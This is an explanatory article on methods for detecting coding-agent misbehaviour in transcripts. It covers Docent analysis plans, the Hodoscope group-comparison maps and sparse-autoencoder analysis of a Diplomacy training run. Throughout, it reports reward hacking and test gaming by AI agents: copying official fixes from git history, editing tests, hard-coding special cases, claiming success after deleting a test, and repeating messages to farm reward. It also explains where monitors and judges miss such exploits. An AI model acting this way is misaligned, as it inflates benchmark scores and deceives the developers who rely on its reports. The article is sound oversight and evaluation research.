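Transluce explains that a step can cite only the items passed directly into it. Step 4 in the table receives summaries, so it can cite summaries but not transcripts. To check a category, a reader has to go to a cited summary and from there to the transcript. If step 2 described a harmless action as a mistake, the summary cited in step 4 will seem to support the category.

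### What the SWE-rebench demonstration left out

Transluce demonstrated analysis plans on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that tests agents on recent changes to real software projects. It asked Claude Code to score runs for possible cheating and reports finding cases in about 15 minutes. The plan's query step selected 200 runs that had solved their task. In the reading step, GPT-5.5 read each run and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 10, with reasons and citations.

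Transluce designed the plans to expose errors that coding agents make when they analyse data, and each of those errors could occur in this small plan. For example, an agent could misread the data. The query identifies successful runs by checking that a field called `resolved` equals 1, so it would exclude any run with no value in that field, without an error message. The results table wouldn't reveal the problem, because the query would select other runs to make up the 200. A person who reads the query can see the condition and check whether the field is complete.

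Another error is to make an unjustified assumption, and this query rests on the assumption that only successful runs matter. That is reasonable for Transluce's stated purpose of finding out how much of a benchmark score reflects real ability, because a failed run adds nothing to the score. It would be a bad choice for studying how agents behave, because the sample leaves out any agent that looked for the official solution and didn't find it, or that failed and claimed success anyway.

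The third error is cherry-picking, where the coding agent quotes a few striking runs and bases its account on them. The reading step makes this easier to catch because it scores all 200 runs, so a reviewer can check those with low and middling scores as well as the examples in the agent's report.

The sample also leaves out all but the first 200 successful runs, which the query selects in order of identification number. This works as well as a random draw if the numbers are random, but if they follow upload order, the sample could come mostly from one model or a few projects. Even a random sample of 200 would have a 67% chance of missing a kind of cheating that occurred in one of every 500 successful runs.

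An analyst can see all these choices in the plan but doesn't have to look at them. Docent can approve steps automatically, and Transluce's own example prompts include an instruction to "Auto accept reading plan edits and generate a report". The analyst can still inspect the plan afterwards, but has less reason to question the query once the report is finished. Pilditch and colleagues argue that reviewers need to inspect both the supporting passages in the transcripts and how the automated analysis produced its results. Checking how the results were produced is much easier with an analysis plan than with a coding agent's own log.

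### Behaviours nobody asked about

The main objection to a tool like Docent, that a search finds only what someone thought to ask for, is too strong if taken literally, because a question can be very broad. Zhong and colleagues make this criticism of query-led tools in general. In the original release, Docent found behaviour that nobody would have described in a query. After failing a task repeatedly, GPT-4o wrote nonsense about "chestnut facts" and tried to "re-examine for latent conceptual derivation".

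But any reader would find that behaviour odd, whereas an agent that runs `git show` looks like it is doing its job, as Claude Opus 4.6's mistake over `git log` showed. A broad question helps most with behaviour that the judge already finds strange, so what gets found depends less on the analyst's query and more on the judge's idea of what is normal.

Transluce also widens the search with recursive clustering. In Transluce's example, a judge reads each failed run and names its key failure. A model groups these failures into broad categories, then divides the transcripts within each category into narrower groups. The model keeps dividing until the groups are specific enough for a developer to act on but still common in the data. "Environment problems" might divide into "missing software" and "no network access", and "missing software" into individual packages.

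Recursive clustering adds detail as it goes, unlike Clio's hierarchy, which loses detail at each level. Each round can return to the transcripts, so it may recover something the first summaries left out. The method can therefore find a specific failure that nobody named at the start.

The starting question still limits what the method can find. The run with the copied fix passed its tests, so an analysis of failed runs would never include it. A judge that names one key failure per run will tend to leave out a second, stranger one. The method is also designed to find common failures, and one version of the prompt in Transluce's documentation subdivides only the top three categories. A serious failure that happened twice in 1,000 runs would probably be dropped in the first round.

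An analyst could avoid some of this by including successful runs and asking a more neutral question, such as "how did the agent arrive at the code it submitted?" An accurate answer for the copied fix would mention the project history, whether or not the judge flagged the copying as a problem. The analyst would then have to notice that answer among hundreds of ordinary ones. Transluce's published examples show that Docent can find real faults and odd behaviour quickly. But Transluce chose which examples to present, and they don't include an estimate of how much Docent misses.

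## Comparing groups of agents: Hodoscope

Claude Opus 4.6 judged an agent's use of `git log` to be routine, but Zhong and colleagues had shown it only that one action, copied word for word from a single run by the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1. The first SWE-bench evaluation of iQuest-Coder-V1 used outdated software images, which left the official fixes visible in the project history.

A judge that had read the whole run, including what the agent did with the fix, might have done better. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as judges on 3,010 samples of good and bad behaviour, and found that they varied widely in how often they missed misbehaviour and how often they raised false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the exploit when given a description of it, but someone has to discover an exploit before anyone can describe it.

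Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope for that earlier stage. Unlike Docent, it works without a question from the user. It compares how several groups of agents behave and shows where they differ, and a person then decides whether a difference is misbehaviour.

### Why differences between groups

The method relies on misbehaviour usually being spread unevenly. One model may have learned a trick that others haven't. For example, METR found that powerful models from OpenAI's o3 onwards exploited tests in more sophisticated ways than earlier models. One benchmark may also have a loophole that others lack, so the same model behaves differently there. An analyst can therefore look for misbehaviour by comparing several models on one benchmark, or one model under several conditions.

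Comparing groups of agents can reveal behaviours that a search for rare actions could miss. If an agent copies old code in one of every six actions, copying is common in its logs and stands out only in comparison with agents that do it less.

### From actions to a map

Hodoscope splits each run into actions and has GPT-5.2 summarise each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The prompt forbids names of files, functions and projects, because Zhong and colleagues found that rare nouns dominate the summaries' embeddings and create spurious clusters. For example, printing lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, a web framework, becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". The researchers tuned the prompt on 19 ordinary actions, none of them cheating, until similar actions from different projects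 had similar embeddings.

The prompt also tells the model to leave out the content of successful output, which limits what the map can show. If an agent opened a file that contained the test answers, the summary would probably be the one above, and the action would appear among thousands of legitimate reads. Copying from git history is easier to separate because it needs unusual commands.

An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers. A method called t-SNE then places the actions on a flat map so that those with similar embeddings tend to be close together. Before this step, Hodoscope adds slightly shifted copies of the smaller groups' actions until all groups are the same size, because large groups could otherwise dominate the layout. It discards the copies once the map is finished.

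Next, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group fills each part of the map. It puts a small bell-shaped bump over every action and averages the bumps within a group, a technique called kernel density estimation. Every group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so the comparison is between shares of behaviour and not raw counts. For $K$ groups, the density difference for group $g$ at point $p$ is

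$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p),$$

which is the group's own density minus the mean density of the others. The map shows positive values in red and negative values in blue. A reviewer can click on any point to read the summary and the original action.

For people who would rather have a list, Hodoscope also ranks each group's actions. The first is the one with the largest density difference. After that, every remaining action $i$ gets the score

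$$w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert,$$

where $x_i$ is its position on the map, $S$ is the set of actions already chosen, and $w$ converts the density difference to a weight between 0 and 1. The highest score goes next. This is density-weighted farthest-point sampling, and it favours actions that are typical of the group but far from anything the reviewer has already seen.

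### An example with three models

Suppose models A, B and C have attempted the same coding tasks, and the reviewer wants to know what is distinctive about A. The table gives invented densities at four places on the map. A weight of 0 marks the most negative difference, 0.1 means no difference, and 1 marks the largest positive difference.

| Place on the map | A | B | C | Mean of B and C | $\Delta_A$ | Weight |
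|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from project history | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | +0.10 | 1.00 |
| Writing small test scripts | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | +0.04 | 0.46 |
| Running the test suite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Reading source files | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

Model A mostly runs tests, so a list ordered by A's own density would start with a test run. The comparison puts copying first instead. For second place, another copying action only 0.2 units away scores 1.00 × 0.2 = 0.20, a small script 1.5 units away scores 0.46 × 1.5 = 0.69, and a test run 3 units away scores 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. The reviewer therefore sees the script next, though it is probably harmless. Model A simply tends to write scripts, and the calculation cannot distinguish that habit from cheating.

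### The Commit0 discovery

To prevent copying, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Commit0*, blocked agents from fetching the original code of the benchmark's 54 Python libraries from the web. But OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents, ran a version of the benchmark that gave each agent a copy of the project with its full history, including the deleted code that the agent was supposed to rewrite.

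Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and found a cluster of git-history commands that was far denser for MiniMax-M2.5 than for the other models. In these commands, the agent browsed the history, found a version with the original code and copied it. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the fix, which gives agents only the latest version of each project, and reports the results of rerunning the models.

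The reported scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which fits the benchmark's smaller set of 16 libraries. If the scores come from that set, the percentages correspond to numbers of libraries as follows.

| Model | Libraries passed, before and after | Runtime in seconds, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8, then 3 | 376, then 1,404 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4, then 2 | 826, then 2,947 |
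| GPT-5.2-Codex | 10, then 8 | 838, then 1,079 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 5, then 3 | 1,411, then 1,033 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 3, then 1 | 2,314, then 2,921 |

The case against MiniMax-M2.5's original score is strong. It lost five of its eight libraries, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, its runtime nearly quadrupled, and the transcripts show the copying. The other four models each lost two libraries, so luck could explain the drop for any one of them. DeepSeek's model ran faster after the repair, though we would expect it to slow down if copying had been saving it time. Neubig says more cautiously that the drops suggest "some degree of git history usage across models".

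So the premise held on Commit0 only as a matter of degree. If $m$ of the 14 other models had copied as much as MiniMax-M2.5, and the rest not at all, MiniMax-M2.5's density difference would have been $1 - m/14$ of what it would have been if none had copied. That fraction is 71% for four such models and zero for all 14.

### Two known exploits

Zhong and colleagues also ran Hodoscope on two sets of transcripts containing exploits that others had already reported. One set came from ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks are deliberately unsolvable, so an agent can pass only by cheating. They compared GPT-5's 26,375 actions on these tasks with its 6,966 actions on the original, solvable versions. The map showed separate clusters for editing the tests, adding special cases to the code, and storing hidden state to satisfy a particular test. Asking a judge to look for "cheating" would have returned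 all three mixed together.

In the other set, iQuest-Coder-V1 was compared with four other models on SWE-bench. Only 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions (about 2%) used `git log`, but they formed a visible cluster.

The researchers report that each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes of human review and at most 12 actions. They did the reviewing themselves, and people who hadn't built the tool might well be slower. ImpossibleBench is also an unusually favourable case, because its designers made one group of tasks that forces cheating and another that doesn't. An analyst with a new benchmark has to guess which groups to compare.

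### Ranks against random sampling

Zhong and colleagues measured the saving in effort by the position of the first confirmed case in the reading order. They used a fixed rule to decide what counted as a case, such as an edit to a test file. They repeated the measurement ten times for each set of transcripts, each time using a random half of every group's actions and a new map. The table gives the average position of the first case, with the standard deviation where they reported one.

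| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Own density only, no comparison of groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Distance only, no density | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| No summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

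Hodoscope beats random order by a factor of 6 to 23. A reviewer reads the equivalent of less than 5% of one average transcript before reaching the first case.

The second row partly undercuts the paper's main idea of comparing groups. Comparing groups made a large difference on ImpossibleBench, but on Commit0 and iQuest a ranking that ignored the other groups did about as well. This is probably because git-history commands produce nearly identical summaries, which form a dense cluster whether or not other models' summaries fall there too. Hodoscope found those two exploits mainly through its summaries and its preference for dense areas.

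Summaries mattered most on iQuest, where embedding the raw text instead of summaries moved the first case from 3rd place to 31st. Model quality mattered little, as GPT-4o-mini and an older embedding model did about as well as the defaults. Cheaper models could therefore reduce the cost, though the default set-up cost only about $35 for the 11,855 actions in the iQuest comparison.

HDBSCAN is a standard clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without needing their number in advance and treats scattered points as noise. Zhong and colleagues fitted it to the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they matched the resulting clusters. They used the known answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each set (128, 256 and 2). HDBSCAN still did worse than Hodoscope on every set, and on iQuest it did much worse than random order.

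The researchers' explanation is that HDBSCAN gives a high rank to any action the other groups don't share, including one-off oddities, whereas Hodoscope also requires the target group to do it often. This helps Hodoscope find exploits that the group uses often, but it would give a lower rank to an alarming action that an agent took only once. The comparison also provides little evidence about clustering in general, because the researchers ran HDBSCAN on the flat map instead of the original embeddings.

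### How common the targets were

If a set of $N$ actions in random order contains $M$ cases, the first case appears on average at position

$$\frac{N+1}{M+1},$$

or roughly one divided by the prevalence. First cases at positions 6, 91 and 29 therefore imply prevalences of about 17%, 1% and 3%. The researchers' own counts agree: 163 of MiniMax-M2.5's 940 actions, 297 of the 26,375 on ImpossibleBench, and 132 of iQuest's 4,006 (this last rule counts any `git log` or `git show`, so it may include some innocent ones).

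None of these behaviours is very rare. On Commit0, someone reading actions at random would have found the copying within minutes. A behaviour that occurred in ten of the 26,375 ImpossibleBench actions would take about 2,400 random draws to find on average, and these experiments don't show whether Hodoscope would find it sooner.

Reading the top 20 actions in Hodoscope's order turned up an average of 5.6 confirmed cases for Commit0, 1.2 for ImpossibleBench and 1.3 for iQuest. The numbers are low partly by design, because the ranking moves away from areas it has already covered. But the rules recognise only one kind of misbehaviour per set, so a second, unnoticed exploit in Commit0 would not have changed any figure in the table.

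The measure favours the method in two further ways. It starts with the misbehaving group, although a reviewer facing 15 models wouldn't know which list to open. It also assumes that the reviewer recognises a case on sight, although Claude Opus 4.6 examined one and didn't flag it. The red patch on the map does give a person a clue that Claude lacked. It shows that the misbehaving model reads the project history much more than the others do, which is at least a reason to ask why.

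### What a flat map distorts

A flat map can't preserve all the distances among points with 3,072 coordinates. Zhong and colleagues tried several methods, including principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the plane where it spreads out most. They chose t-SNE because its clusters were the easiest to interpret. That is reasonable for a visual tool, but the clusters on the map may not exist in the original data.

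The trouble comes from how t-SNE treats distance. For each point $i$, it converts the distance $d_{ij}$ to every other point $j$ into a probability that $j$ is a neighbour,

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)},$$

and then arranges the map so that similar probabilities, calculated from distances on the map, match these as closely as possible. It sets $\sigma_i$ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number called the perplexity.

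Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the map stay the same. But a large $C$ makes all the points almost equally far apart. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that data with barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same map as data with strongly separated ones. The map therefore can't show how distinct two behaviours are.

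t-SNE can also split a group of similar actions. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) shows that t-SNE can separate overlapping groups, and that a low perplexity can split data with no clusters into small false ones. Suppose 6% of model A's actions and 6% of model B's are running tests, and t-SNE splits these into two patches. If one patch has 4% of A's actions and 2% of B's, and the other has the reverse, the overlay for A will show one red patch and one blue patch, although both models run tests equally often.

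t-SNE can also hide outliers among ordinary points. Bergam and colleagues took 5,050 records of financial activity, 1% of them fraudulent, and found that t-SNE mixed the frauds in with ordinary users while PCA kept most of them separate. They conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting outliers. On ImpossibleBench, the test-file edits were about as rare as those frauds, but Hodoscope still found one quickly, presumably because the edits resembled each other. Exploits that each looked different would be more like the frauds, so t-SNE might hide them.

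Hodoscope's density estimate can itself create false differences between groups of different sizes. The width of the bumps is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$ for a group of $n$ actions, so smaller groups get wider, flatter bumps. The impossible tasks on ImpossibleBench have 3.8 times as many actions as the original ones. If both groups were equally spread out over the map and had the same share of their actions in some very tight cluster, the larger group's density at the cluster's centre would be higher by a factor of $3.8^{2/5}$, or about 1.7, and the cluster would wrongly look distinctive. The test-file edits would stand out even without this effect if GPT-5 rarely edited tests on the original tasks. Drawing the same number of actions from each group before estimating the densities would remove the effect.

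Most of these errors only waste the reviewer's time, since anyone who clicks on a false cluster can read the actions and see that they are ordinary. But reading examples from a red patch can't confirm that one model does something more than another. To check that, the analyst should count the behaviour in the original transcripts of every group, by keyword if it has fixed wording.

### What the ten reruns establish

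The ten maps for each set of transcripts test whether the ranking depended on a lucky layout or a handful of actions. Hodoscope's ranking appears to depend little on either. It reached a case at position 1 every time on Commit0 and within a few places of the average on the other two sets, while several of the alternatives varied widely.

But every rerun used the same summaries and embeddings, so the reruns don't test them. Two random halves of the data share about half of their actions, and all the actions come from the same agent runs, so the reruns don't show how well the method would work on new agent runs. A behaviour that occurred only once would be missing from about half the reruns.

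Repetition also can't expose a distortion that t-SNE produces consistently. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped 500 random points with no structure. At a perplexity of 2, the map seemed to show dramatic clusters, and other random draws at the same setting would tend to look clustered too. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend looking at maps with several perplexities, which Zhong and colleagues don't report doing. Making the maps with PCA as well would be a useful test, because PCA distorts the data differently.

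### Passing the examples to a judge

Once a person has recognised an exploit on the map, a judge can look for more instances of it. Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench. They picked six suspicious actions from the clusters and added them to a judge's prompt, with a comment on why each was cheating. The original prompt already included instructions to look for cheating and a rule that changing the tests was never acceptable.

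They measured each judge's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random cheating run a higher suspicion score than a random honest run (guessing gets 0.5). They also measured its recall, the share of cheating runs it flags, at a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs.

| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Recall without examples | Recall with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
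| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The examples helped the two weakest judges, although GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at the strict threshold. They lowered the strongest judge's recall by 28 points. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led it to focus on particular tricks instead of reasoning more broadly, even though the prompt said that the list was incomplete. They tried only one set of six examples, so a different set might do less harm. Anyone who adds newly discovered examples to a judge's prompt should test the judge again, because the examples can make it miss cases it previously caught.

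The last row also shows how well a strong judge can do with no examples. This is consistent with the `git log` test, because the ImpossibleBench judges read whole runs and their prompt mentioned changing the tests, one of the main ways to cheat there. Neither experiment tested a strong judge on a complete run containing an exploit that its prompt didn't mention, which is the case Hodoscope is meant for.

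### When the comparison fails

Zhong and colleagues state three limits on what Hodoscope can find. Hodoscope needs a second group of runs to compare with. Without one, it can rank actions only by the group's own density, and on ImpossibleBench this meant reading an average of 62 actions instead of 4. A company that has just deployed its first agent may have no suitable second group, and a poorly chosen one will fill the map with differences that only reflect different tasks.

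Misbehaviour that every group shares produces little or no difference between the groups. This could become a bigger problem if developers train their models in similar ways, since the models may then learn the same tricks. Comparing one model across several benchmarks would still help if the trick depends on a loophole that only some of the benchmarks have, but not if the model uses the trick on all of them.

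The third limit is that a behaviour found in only one or a few runs may never form a visible cluster. The researchers say that overcoming this would probably require further assumptions or a more targeted search.

Hodoscope analyses actions one at a time, so it can miss behaviour that is only suspicious when several actions are considered together. The paper doesn't discuss this limitation. In the overselling that Zhang's judge flagged, for example, an agent deleted a test and later claimed full success. On Hodoscope's map, these would be two unconnected points among many similar ones, because agents often delete files and report success.

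## Explaining a training run: hypotheses from Diplomacy games

Hodoscope compares different agents, or one agent under different conditions. Analysts can compare earlier and later versions of one agent in the same way, to learn what training is teaching it. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using 1,800 transcripts from two training runs in which a language model learned to play the board game Diplomacy. A training run is the whole process of training one model, so it contains many games.

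Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. They negotiate, then submit their orders at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. In the "full-press" version, they can send each other any message. The agent played France and used tool calls to send messages, write a diary and move its armies and fleets.

The model was trained by reinforcement learning. After each batch of games, the training software adjusted it to make behaviour from higher-scoring games more likely. Scores kept improving in one of the two training runs and levelled off in the other. Most of the analysis used 900 games from the run that kept improving, 36 from each of its first 25 batches. The scores showed that the agent was getting better, but not what it was doing differently.

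### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the Google model that Yan and colleagues used to analyse the games, each list has 5,376 numbers. A single number rarely stands for a single concept. The usual explanation is that several concepts share the same numbers in overlapping ways. *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (2025) summarises this idea, which is called the superposition hypothesis.

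A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that tries to separate these concepts. It converts the activations $x$ into a much longer list $a$, then uses that list to rebuild the original:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

The network learns the matrices $W$ and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$, and $\sigma$ turns negative values into zeros. In a common version, training makes

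$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

as small as possible. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the network for using many entries of $a$ at once. With only a few entries active on each token, each one tends to specialise in something, such as royal titles. These entries are called features, and a feature fires on a token when its value is above zero. Yan and colleagues used an SAE with about 262,000 features.

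An SAE learns its features without a predefined list of concepts, so the features start without names. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) label a feature by showing a language model ten phrases on which it fires and ten on which it doesn't. The label may be wrong, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common check in which a model uses only the label to predict where the feature will fire.

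Researchers first applied SAEs to language models to study the models themselves, but Jiang and colleagues use them to study text. They pass text from any source through a "reader" model and treat the features that fire as tags on the text. The reader model, Gemma, can therefore tag the Diplomacy transcripts without having played the games. The tags describe what Gemma detects in the transcripts, not what happened inside the model that played.

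Here are invented values for two features on a four-word message.

| Feature | "Your" | "Emperor" | "demands" | "Belgium" | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal titles | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ultimatums | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Jiang and colleagues keep the maximum, which shows whether a concept appears anywhere in a text. For the Diplomacy games, Yan and colleagues got their best results from the sum, which also reflects how often the concept appears.

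To test their method, Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with an odd combination of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them in some orderings of the texts but not others. All their texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens, whereas a Diplomacy transcript has about 50,000.

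### From features and summaries to hypotheses

To find out what changed over training, Yan and colleagues kept only the features that fired on the agent's own words. They combined each feature's activations into one value per game and calculated the rank correlation between that value and the batch number. The correlation is 1 if the feature always rises, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if it has no trend. They used eight scoring methods in all, because different methods highlighted different features.

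A language model then explained the top features and rated how interesting they were from 1 to 5. The researchers normally dropped those rated below 3. In a further step called Meta-Autointerp, a model grouped the rest into themes, called meta-features, and wrote a hypothesis for each. One meta-feature combined four features, including references to Napoleon, talk of empire and royal titles. The hypothesis for it was that the agent increasingly played the part of an emperor. Counts of related keywords also rose over training.

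The other method used summaries instead of features. A language model summarized each transcript in about 10,000 tokens, quoting the agent's messages and diary entries (Clio's summaries are two sentences at most). It then condensed the 36 summaries from each batch into one. Finally, a model read the batch summaries in order and proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses about what had changed.

The summaries produced hypotheses about whole games, such as more alliances against Germany and fewer early eliminations. The features produced hypotheses about wording and local habits, such as ultimatums, formal treaty language and garbled text. Because the two methods produced different kinds of hypotheses, Yan and colleagues recommend using both.

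### Plausible hypotheses and useful ones

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They counted a hypothesis as helpful if it improved their understanding of the training and they would want to explore it further. They also judged whether each hypothesis's meaning was clear.

An automated test instead measured whether a hypothesis helped an LLM judge tell early training from late. The judge saw two 250-token passages, one from each stage, and guessed which was later, both with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount over 50 pairs of passages.

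| Source of hypotheses | Helpful (experts, 0 to 1) | Clear (experts, 0 to 1) | Passed the prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 21% (3 of 14) |
| Meta-features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 90% |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 45% |

Experts slightly preferred summaries to meta-features, but with 42 ratings for one and 60 for the other, the gap of 0.05 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.065. The gap in the last column is very large. Most of the hypotheses that experts were keenest to pursue didn't measurably help the judges tell early play from late.

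Yan and colleagues then gave the guessing task to 32 volunteers, who supplied 277 responses on 18 hypotheses. Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right 48% of the time, about chance level. Accuracy rose to 100% with the best hypothesis, that the agent increasingly used phrases like "my territory", and fell to zero with the worst, that the agent struggled less with the tool for submitting orders. Seven of the 12 hypotheses from features helped, compared with one of the six from summaries.

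These figures are rough. Each hypothesis had about eight responses, and someone who guesses will get at least six out of eight right 14% of the time. The paper defines the effect of a hypothesis as the change in accuracy on the same pairs of passages. But every row of its results implies the same 48% baseline, which suggests that the paper compared each hypothesis with an overall average. If so, some of the apparent effects could come from pairs that were easier or harder than usual.

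People given a useless hint should score about 50%, so the scores near zero need an explanation. Yan and colleagues point out that some passages contained no example of the behaviour, as in several pairs for the hypothesis about foreign languages. Volunteers may also have misread the direction of the change. All three hypotheses about something that decreases during training scored 25% or less, which would happen if volunteers assumed that the passage showing the behaviour came later. If so, clearer wording might make those hypotheses useful.

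### Duplicate diary entries

The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during the game's movement phases. Predictably, it learned to send the same message repeatedly, and one feature picked this up. While looking into this by hand, the researchers noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Two features tracked the two behaviours, and the researchers confirmed both by matching text patterns in the transcripts.

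This is a real discovery about the agent, and its confirmation doesn't depend on whether a feature's label is right. None of the six summary hypotheses in the volunteer study mentions repetition. But a person made the last step, from messages to diaries, so the features alone weren't enough to find the behaviour.

Yan and colleagues interpret the diary entries as reward hacking that spread to a similar but unrewarded action. Text matching can't test that explanation, because the agent might have become more repetitive for some other reason, such as copying from its own earlier output. Training again without the message reward would help settle the question, because duplicate entries should become rarer if the reward caused them.

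The researchers also used features to compare the successful training run with the failed one. From batch 6, a classifier using 20 features could tell fairly well which run a transcript came from, although the two runs' rewards didn't separate until batch 9. The classifier relied mainly on one feature, which corresponded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The failed agent never learned to use this tool correctly. This is a useful diagnosis, but comparing two runs can't show that the feature would predict failure in others, because any two runs will differ in many ways.

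### Two million correlations

With 262,000 features and eight scoring methods, the search covers about 2.1 million correlations. This creates a multiple comparisons problem, because about 105,000 of the correlations would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if no feature had any real trend.

For $n$ independent games and a feature with no trend, the rank correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of

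$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

which is 0.033 for 900 games. The largest of 2.1 million such correlations would be about five standard deviations from zero, or 0.17. (The eight methods overlap, but counting each feature only once still gives 0.15.) A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be safe from this kind of luck if the games were independent. They aren't fully independent, because the same version of the agent played all 36 games in a batch. In the extreme case where each batch amounts to a single observation, $n$ is 25 and luck alone could produce a correlation of about 0.8. The truth lies somewhere between.

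The usual remedy is to choose hypotheses using some of the transcripts and test them on held-out ones, where a pattern that arose by chance is unlikely to recur. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selects SAE features on one part of its text and evaluates them on another. It also scores random directions in the model's activations, to see how high a meaningless feature can score. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that methods that generate hypotheses on this scale need statistical tests designed for it.

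Yan and colleagues do not describe a held-out set. They tested hypotheses from features on passages where the feature fired most strongly, so some of these passages may have come from the games that produced the hypothesis, or even been the same passages. If a feature was selected because it rises in these 900 games, a judge reading them will tend to find it more common in the later ones, even if the rise would not appear in new games.

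Holding out some games would not show whether a habit such as imperial role-play is specific to one training run, because all the games come from the same run. Testing that requires a new run with the same settings and a different random seed.

Length could also create false trends. The sum of a feature's activations grows with the number of words, so if the agent wrote more as training went on, which a reward for every message would encourage, many unrelated features would rise together. About 60% of the features did correlate positively with training, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers adjusted the keyword counts for length, so those counts avoid the problem. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how to account for a factor such as length when selecting features.

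### How the test passages favour features

The prediction test can also make a false hypothesis look accurate, and held-out data wouldn't fix this. To test whether a behaviour increased, the researchers paired a late passage where the feature fired strongly with a random early passage. Suppose imperial role-play appears in 10% of passages throughout training, so the hypothesis that it increases is false. The late passage will always contain it, and the early one will lack it 90% of the time. A judge who believes the hypothesis and recognises the behaviour will be right in those cases and in half of the rest, for an accuracy of 95%. If both passages were random, the judge's accuracy would be 50%.

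When Yan and colleagues used random passages from both periods, the average gain in accuracy from features fell from 8.0 to 7.0 points, and the gain from summaries stayed at 8.3. This suggests that most of the average gain didn't come from how the passages were selected. But they don't give a separate figure for meta-features, which had the 90% pass rate.

The average gains also make the contrast between the methods look smaller. Summaries had a slightly higher average gain than features, although fewer than half as many passed the test. A few very successful hypotheses could have raised the average for summaries.

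A 250-token passage is about 0.5% of a transcript. That is enough to detect an ultimatum or a royal title, but not to show that the agent gets eliminated less often in the early years of the game. For summary hypotheses, the researchers centred the passage on a quotation the summariser had cited, which helps only if one quotation can show the trend. They acknowledge that short passages put summaries at a particular disadvantage. The 21% pass rate therefore measures how many of these hypotheses help a judge with short extracts, and some that failed may still be true. A program could check the elimination hypothesis directly from the game results.

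The prompts also favoured the meta-feature hypotheses, because only those were written for a test like this. The meta-feature prompt called for descriptions specific enough for a monitor to tell samples from the two periods apart, with examples of the words to look for. The summary prompt called for a "concise description". A fairer comparison would rewrite the summary hypotheses in the same detailed form and give the judge much longer extracts.

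### Counting three judges as one or three

Three language models judged each of the 50 pairs, and the researchers pooled the 150 judgements. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the judgements that the hypothesis changed. If the hypothesis made no real difference, it should turn wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse.

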